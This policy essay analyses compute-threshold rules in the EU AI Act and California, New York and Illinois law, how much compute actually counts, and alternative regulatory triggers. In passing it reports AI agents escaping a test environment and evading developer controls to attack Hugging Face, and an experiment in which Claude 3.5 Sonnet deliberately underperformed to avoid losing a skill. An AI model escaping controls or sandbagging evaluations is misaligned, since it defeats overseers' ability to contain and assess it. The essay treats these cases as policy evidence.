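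EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, according to an October update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The systemic-risk threshold appears unchanged, since Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) still gave it as 10^25 that month.

The state laws are narrower. Most of California's requirements apply only when both the model and its developer exceed their thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model, according to the National Law Review. Illinois and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

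A bad threshold is also harder to correct in the states than in the EU. The Commission can adjust the EU number without a new statute, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first report due by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered and whether developers could tell before training begins. The Illinois agency's first report is not due until 2029.

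In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of over $100 million. He objected that concentrating on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, so a mistake about which models to cover would burden them less, but it doesn't address Newsom's objection about the models that the threshold misses. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, drafts of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature on dangers from smaller developers, but the final law left this out.

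### What counts towards the total?

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought regulators should ignore the compute used in this later training, because scaling laws described only pre-training, fine-tuning typically added about 1 per cent to the total, and nobody wanted to remeasure a model after each small change.

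The second of these reasons is weaker now. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that Heim also co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason for an exception. The EU and California both count later stages, so a developer whose model finishes pre-training at 6 × 10^25 FLOP can cross California's threshold by using another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.

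Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data written by another model, can also push a model over a threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 10 trillion of them written by Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the EU threshold, but generating the synthetic data takes another 8.1 × 10^24, and the total of 1.44 × 10^25 is above it. The EU Act's preamble expressly includes synthetic data generation. California's definition doesn't mention it, so a court would have to decide whether it is part of "the original training run".

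Compute thresholds are harder to apply to companies that build on somebody else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and California added Alibaba's compute to Airbnb's, Airbnb might count as a frontier developer. It might not know this, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used. But if California didn't count the original training compute, a company could release a very capable product based on a downloaded model with hardly any oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI business.

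The statute's wording makes the Airbnb problem less likely than Curl fears. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a natural reading, Airbnb would have to use 10^26 operations itself to qualify. The definition would then cover too few developers, since almost nobody who adapts a downloaded model will ever use that much.

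Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original figure is unknown and the original model poses systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This solves the problem of undisclosed compute but sets a very high bar. At $2 a chip-hour, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP costs nearly $5 million, while a company could remove a model's safety training for a tiny fraction of that.

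Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is another way to end up below the threshold. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it private, and releases a student trained with 5 × 10^24. Curl warns that developers could escape SB 53 this way unless the state also counts the teacher's compute. But this company is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, and if its revenue is high enough, it must also assess the risks of using the teacher internally. It does avoid publishing a transparency report on the student, the model that the public uses. Distillation is a more effective way around the law for a company that imitates another developer's model, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing with Claude.

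New York's original bill had a separate test for distilled models, which covered those that cost at least $5 million in compute. The final law dropped this test. CSIS thinks the legislators realised that a rule naming one technique would not cover later ones, much as drug laws that list one precursor do not cover its replacement.

Erben and colleagues also mention model merging, which combines the parameters of existing models. Averaging two models that each took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train requires almost no additional computation. Adding together the compute used to train both gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold but may overstate how powerful the merged model is. Counting only the computation used for merging ignores nearly all the work behind the model.

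### Can outsiders check the figure?

Regulators need to check the figures that developers declare and find training runs that nobody declared. Erben and colleagues discuss methods for both.

For declared runs, an inspector can compare the two ways of estimating compute. A developer that understated its training tokens would also have to understate its chip-hours, and a cloud company's bills might contradict the lower figure. Judging by the Llama example, the two estimates are likely to differ by 10 to 25 per cent. That doesn't matter for a model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would leave an inspector unable to tell whether a model declared at 9 × 10^25 had really taken 1.1 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler consider small differences in method unimportant, because the compute behind the largest models was growing fourfold each year. At that rate, an error of 20 per cent equals less than two months of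 growth. But small errors still matter if a developer deliberately stops just short of the threshold.

To detect undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about three months on 32,000 modern chips, and that many chips are hard to hide from the companies that sell them or supply their electricity. But a large AI company keeps such clusters busy all year with customers' requests and experiments, so finding a cluster doesn't reveal what it is being used for. An employee who knows about the run may be a better source, and California and Illinois protect employees who report safety problems.

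It can also be unclear when a developer must report a model. EU law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. At that point a developer knows its budget but may not have decided how much reinforcement learning will follow. They say officials need to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

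A more basic weakness of the state laws is that they rely on developers' own compute counts to determine who is covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, requires transparency reports to include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that believes its model is below the threshold doesn't have to file the report. Illinois also requires audits of large frontier developers, but a company isn't one if, by its own count, all its models stay below 10^26. Requiring every large AI company to declare the compute behind each major model, whether or not it crossed the threshold, would give officials a figure to check. This would add little work, since developers already know the number.

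### How many models are above each threshold?

No model released while the 2023 executive order was in force appears to have passed its general 10^26 threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists xAI's Grok 3 as the first model estimated to have passed it. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order may still have required companies to report training runs that were under way while it was in force.

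Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that the numbers would rise quickly after that. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table shows their median forecasts of how many models would have crossed each threshold, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The last column gives the counts in Epoch AI's data in May 2026, as CSIS reports them.

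| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | Counted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) | About 18 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) | 3 |

Epoch AI similarly forecast around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its most cautious scenario had about 10 by 2027.

The counts are far below the forecasts. Three models were above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), which only matches the low end of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Their method had correctly reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had built it using data from those years, so this test could not show how well it would predict later ones.

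The true numbers are probably higher than 18 and 3, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Epoch AI can include a model only if it can estimate the compute, and most leading companies now keep that secret. Kumar and Manning also cite an Epoch AI count of about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025. A running total cannot fall to 18 a year later, so the two figures must come from different lists or criteria.

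The number of models caught also depends on whether modified versions are counted separately. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A regulator that required a separate report for every substantially modified version would receive many more reports. The forecasts are also running totals, so the 165 models expected by 2028 would include some that nobody uses any more.

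On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some of the most capable models in the world, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Some of the shortfall is probably real, since at least one leading company has been building frontier models below the threshold meant to identify them.

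McCandlish added that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A lower threshold might have covered the model without requiring a report of the attack, which injured nobody. Under the Illinois bill, which closely follows California's law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another provision covers models that deceive their own developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

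Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on November 30 that a threshold of 10^25 would impose costs on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. His objection would be strong against a law that used compute alone, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million. It is much weaker against a law that keeps a revenue test like California's, which exempts companies with less than $500 million a year in revenue from most of the duties.

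## How fast do compute thresholds lose their grip?

On December 4, 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained how in a longer post the same day. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan credits better training methods, which he thinks have recently improved capability more than extra compute has. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run.

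If he is right, a company could build the most capable models without counting as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The New York and Illinois laws would have the same gap.

Anthropic did not publish a total for any model or say which of its models had exceeded 10^26. McCandlish added only that many had used much less. His statement also leaves out the three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts. The latest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

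Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If even one of them did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. But it could legally release its models below the threshold without a transparency report. (In practice it publishes long reports on its main models anyway.)

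### The decay calculation

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, describes two large steps. In 2017 and 2018, researchers replaced an older neural network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2022, they corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text.

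Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that such improvements reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Models from different years are hard to compare because developers stop using old tests once they become too easy. The researchers therefore used models that had taken several tests to link those tests, and placed every model on one capability scale. This let them compare how much training compute models from different years had needed to reach the same point on the scale.

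If compute requirements fall by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is:

compute needed = starting compute / *g*^*t*

With *g* = 6, the requirement falls to a tenth when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 6, or about 1.29 years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will therefore need 10^25 in about 15 months.

Other estimates of *g* differ widely. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues (2024) found about threefold progress a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used models from 2023 to 2025 and included later training. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line implied 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average implied 60-fold.

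| Yearly gain | Basis | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The MIRI post measures "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This matters more for a threshold than progress at the frontier, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when the second or tenth company builds it. Catch-up progress is also probably faster, since followers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs. The author forecast about 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A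 threshold would become ten times too high in 40 months at the slow end of that range and in about five months at the fast end.

All of these figures depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute. If those estimates are generally too high, as McCandlish says they are for Anthropic, recent models were more efficient than researchers assumed, and progress has been faster than these figures indicate.

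There are also reasons to expect slower decay. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as with the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. For runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled only about every 13 months, roughly half the usual speed, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers. But 10^18 is a hundred million times smaller than California's threshold, so this is weak evidence about the models that the threshold was meant to catch. It does show that a smooth yearly rate can hide a few large jumps, so a single discovery could leave a threshold badly out of date even if the legislature had planned for a steady decline.

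Progress may also have accelerated in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. On OpenAI's scale, it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is weak evidence about algorithmic progress, since larger training runs also reduce loss. Capability scores have not accelerated to the same extent, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

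Governments probably can't stop the decay by rationing researchers' compute. Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or on a machine with only eight Nvidia H100 chips, so he concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett counted all 36 innovations equally, though, and the half that needed more compute may have mattered more. Developers also need large experiments to find out which ideas still work at full scale, which is one reason Kaplan says compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research.

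### What the decay does to a fixed number

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. At sixfold progress a year, a model that needed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that month would need about 2 × 10^25 by December. By January 2029 it would need 4.6 × 10^23, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. Illinois's first review of its definitions isn't due until 2029.

A compute threshold that marks a fixed level of danger has to come down as training methods improve. The old MTOPS limit on computer exports, by contrast, had to keep rising. A compute threshold may also have to rise if legislators want to cover only the few most advanced models, because the largest training runs keep growing. SB 53 uses a single number, which can't both mark a fixed level of danger and cover only the most advanced models.

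Anthropic's disclosures make the second aim harder to achieve too. Leading developers evidently differ in how efficiently they train, so a threshold low enough to cover the best model from an efficient company will also cover much weaker models from less efficient ones. Some Claude models are far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B but may have been trained with less compute, although Anthropic hasn't published figures that would settle this.

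Smaller training runs are also much harder for inspectors to find. After two years of sixfold annual progress, a developer could use about 900 chips to match a three-month run on 32,000 chips in the same time. backslashN calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter there concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in one such plan, so a negotiated pause in AI development could not last as long.

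### Capabilities that the total doesn't capture

The decay calculation assumes that training compute still measures capability, even though the capability produced by a given amount of compute changes over time. Four common ways of making AI more capable weaken that assumption.

The first is reinforcement learning, which can add far more capability than its share of the total compute would suggest. According to 机器之心, Kaplan compares three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pre-training losses were almost identical (between 0.902 and 0.904). They score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, and Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^26 FLOP includes GPT-4.5 and not o3, so California's threshold would probably have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger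 one. (OpenAI hasn't published either total, so this rests on outside estimates.)

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The effect is also visible across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering.

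Inference compute doesn't count towards a training threshold, however many times a model runs. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard problem, and a computer can check each answer. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and many tasks have no automatic check. But an attacker looking for a flaw in a computer system can often check each attempt automatically, because the break-in either works or doesn't. Each extra attempt costs money, which limits how many people can afford them, though someone who needs to succeed only once may be willing to pay.

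The software around a model can also add capability, for example by giving it a web browser, a place to keep notes, and a way to divide a job among several copies. A company that had no part in the training can add this software months after release, without changing the model. If OpenAI had run only one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the training compute would have been the same.

When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, the student's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have improved some of its mid-sized Opus models by training them partly on the outputs of the larger Mythos. If so, some of the models below 10^26 depended on a training run above it.

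Regulators could count more than a model's own training compute. For distillation, they could add the teacher's compute to the student's, as Curl suggested for SB 53. Inference and agent software are much harder to count, because nobody knows at release how long customers will run a model on a task or what tools they will connect it to. A transparency report describes what the model could do with the tools and time its developer gave it in testing, and those results can be out of date within months even though the training compute hasn't changed.

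### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face incident

There are two public explanations for why OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident too minor for the law's reporting requirement. McCandlish, citing California's November review of AI safety law, blames SB 53's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

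The law in fact has two separate tests, and an incident has to pass both. The model must be a frontier model, with more than 10^26 operations of training behind it. The event must also be a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
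- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Loss of control was the obvious category for the Hugging Face incident, but nobody was hurt. The damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for coverage is under the fourth category, because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. But escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and the state would also have had to show that the escape made a catastrophe materially more likely.

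It is less clear whether the models passed the compute test. According to KQED, they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, and neither model's training compute appears to be public. If both were below 10^26, SB 53 didn't apply to them at all, and McCandlish's explanation is correct but incomplete. But the state's explanation would be enough on its own, whatever the compute threshold.

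California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, illustrates the same point. Its compute threshold was no lower, but its reporting rule also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Developers had to report such an event if it demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been injured. The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have met that definition, provided the models met the compute and cost thresholds. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047.

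Reporting would have informed officials quickly. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The public would not necessarily have found out, because the bill exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

The European Union's rules are a useful comparison because their compute threshold is ten times lower. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the EU's reporting duty also has important limits, although it might seem far better at making developers disclose events like this one. Regulators will need to interpret the duty in light of the law's purpose if they want to hear about similar incidents. The paper mentions two other incidents that came to light later, including the breach of an Australian government health portal. A lower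 compute threshold brings more models within a law, but what their developers have to report still depends on how the law defines an incident.

The recommendations in California's review would change both parts of SB 53. They include broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the compute threshold less important (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

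### The case for keeping a threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the largest training runs still tend to reach new abilities first, so a threshold gives officials early warning. If a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP turns out to be good at designing weapons, its developer has to test it and report on it while the ability is still expensive to reproduce. If the compute needed to match a model falls sixfold a year, somebody could match this one with less than 10^26 FLOP after a little over seven months. Officials can use that time to warn hospitals or software companies.

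Nesov's guesses about Anthropic fit this account. He suggests that Fable 5 may have needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that new methods have since made training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then take about 10^26 FLOP now, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models are still near or above the threshold, and the models below it are mostly smaller ones. But a forum commenter's estimates are a weak basis for policy, and Anthropic could provide the real figures. McCandlish's statement that some models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier also suggests that the warning doesn't always come.

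A second defence is that compute remains scarce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. This is good evidence that few companies can work at the frontier. It supports a threshold for individual models less well, because a company can use most of its compute for experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. A rule that measured one training run would miss nearly all of that compute.

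The third defence is that legislators can lower the threshold, although California would need a new statute to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) identifies which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will affect how the state manages AI risks for years.

### Would 10^25 be better?

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers would have covered about 15 more models in Epoch AI's data for May 2026. Under Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the end of 2026, it would cover about 53 more. Both figures overstate the extra work for regulators, because they include models from companies too small to meet a revenue test like California's and old models that nobody would release again.

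Laws like SB 53 impose a fairly small burden when they cover too many models. A large company would have to write a transparency report on a model that turned out to be harmless, and most large companies already publish something similar. If the threshold is too high, however, a company can release one of the most capable models in the world with no legal duty to describe its risks. Fifteen or even 50 unnecessary reports a year seem acceptable if they prevent that. That judgment might change if developers needed the government's permission to release a model above the threshold.

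David Sacks disagrees. In October, he wrote that a draft federal bill by Anthropic, then circulating in Congress, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He is right that a fixed compute threshold would catch more companies over time, because training gets cheaper as chips improve, though a revenue test like California's would still exempt startups from most of the duties. The bill's wording was also not final. Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the draft as the company's policy ideas translated into legislative language and shared with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026)).

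A stronger objection is that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also soon be out of date. At sixfold progress a year, lowering the threshold tenfold delays this by about 15 months. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would fall below the new threshold in April 2027. Some capable models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are already below it.

Legislators could write a yearly reduction into the law to avoid passing a new statute each time. If they divided the threshold by six every January, it would fall from 10^26 in 2026 to 2.8 × 10^24 in 2028. But they would have to choose the rate in advance, and MIRI's interval for a single year's progress runs from twofold to 200-fold. If true progress were twofold a year, a sixfold reduction would make the 2028 threshold nine times too low, and developers might have to report hundreds of harmless models. If progress were 20-fold,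 the threshold would be about 11 times too high, and developers could again build the models it was meant to catch without reaching it. If an agency could reset the threshold each year, using compute figures that every large developer had to file, the errors would be smaller than under a fixed schedule.

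## What could replace or support a compute threshold?

An agency that reset a compute threshold every year could keep up with cheaper training, but it would still miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning or from the software around a model. Other possible triggers are company size, test results, a model's pre-training loss and how people use the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that none of these is as convenient as compute was when regulators could find the leading developers by tracking who used the most chips and electricity.

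### Regulating the company

An entity-based trigger depends on a company's characteristics or spending, whatever the properties of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure would come from the company's accounts, and duties could begin before the company trained any model.

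They compare AI companies to banks. A drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates banks largely as institutions. AI companies also keep changing their products. Under an entity-based law, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in its systems, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was a new one. The law could also cover risks that no single model creates, such as the theft of a secret training method, or hundreds of small models working together.

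A spending test would cover Anthropic despite its efficient models, because the company spends far more than $1 billion a year. It would also cover a start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers, which SB 53's revenue test would largely exempt. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already treats firms under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

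The main weakness of spending limits is that they can miss small, efficient developers. A 2025 Michigan bill sets lower limits, but it covers a company only if it spends more than $100 million a year and more than $5 million on one model. A start-up that spends $90 million a year, including $70 million on a single training run, would be exempt. At the chip prices used earlier, $70 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B.

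This gap will widen. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching the start-up's model will cost about $2 million after two years, which is below even Michigan's limit for one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and that they have no very good answer. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, which would help regardless of who built the model.

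### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do in tests. Of the alternatives, it is the most closely tied to the harm itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

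Such results arrive late, because testers need a model and enough people to test it on. If 20 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it, a trial needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By the time it ends, the developer may have replaced the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that if a bad result brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

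The results also depend on how much work testers put into the prompts, tools and software around the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for "low-elicitation" and "high-elicitation" testing, which differ in this effort. Two competent testers could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a legal threshold. Outside testers are at a further disadvantage if the developer gives them little access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a 2024 model, raised the concern that British government testers had too little access, and that users with more time could later find abilities the testers had missed.

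Models can also distort the results. In a 2024 experiment, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet simple multiplication problems. It normally got 99 per cent right, but only about a third after reading a document indicating that a score above 50 per cent would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The model is old and the situation was artificial, but a legal threshold for dangerous abilities would create much the same incentive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at recognising tests as they improve, so this trigger may become least reliable for the most capable models.

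Tests also become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93, and the exam can no longer separate the best models. A statute that named a test would need a way to replace it.

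For now, developers mostly choose both the tests and the results that would count as dangerous. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a modest size to run tests chosen by a regulator. But the law would then need another trigger, such as compute or spending, to decide who has to run them.

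### A limit on pre-training loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a measure that reflects better pre-training methods as well as extra compute. A model predicting text gives each possible next token a probability. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, and the pre-training loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

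Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross the first one until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-4o's loss is about 0.90. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be, so the limit would rest on extrapolation, with no evidence that a particular loss is dangerous.

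Loss still has an advantage over compute. A developer that finds a more efficient pre-training method can reach a lower loss without crossing a compute threshold, but a limit on loss would still apply. For this reason, an employee of the research organisation METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers loss a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone.

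Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second company appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this if everyone used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily supply a shared dataset.

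Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised harder problems in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

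In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much this matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, an advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. A limit probably wouldn't slow progress more than this, because developers who couldn't improve pre-training would put more work into later training.

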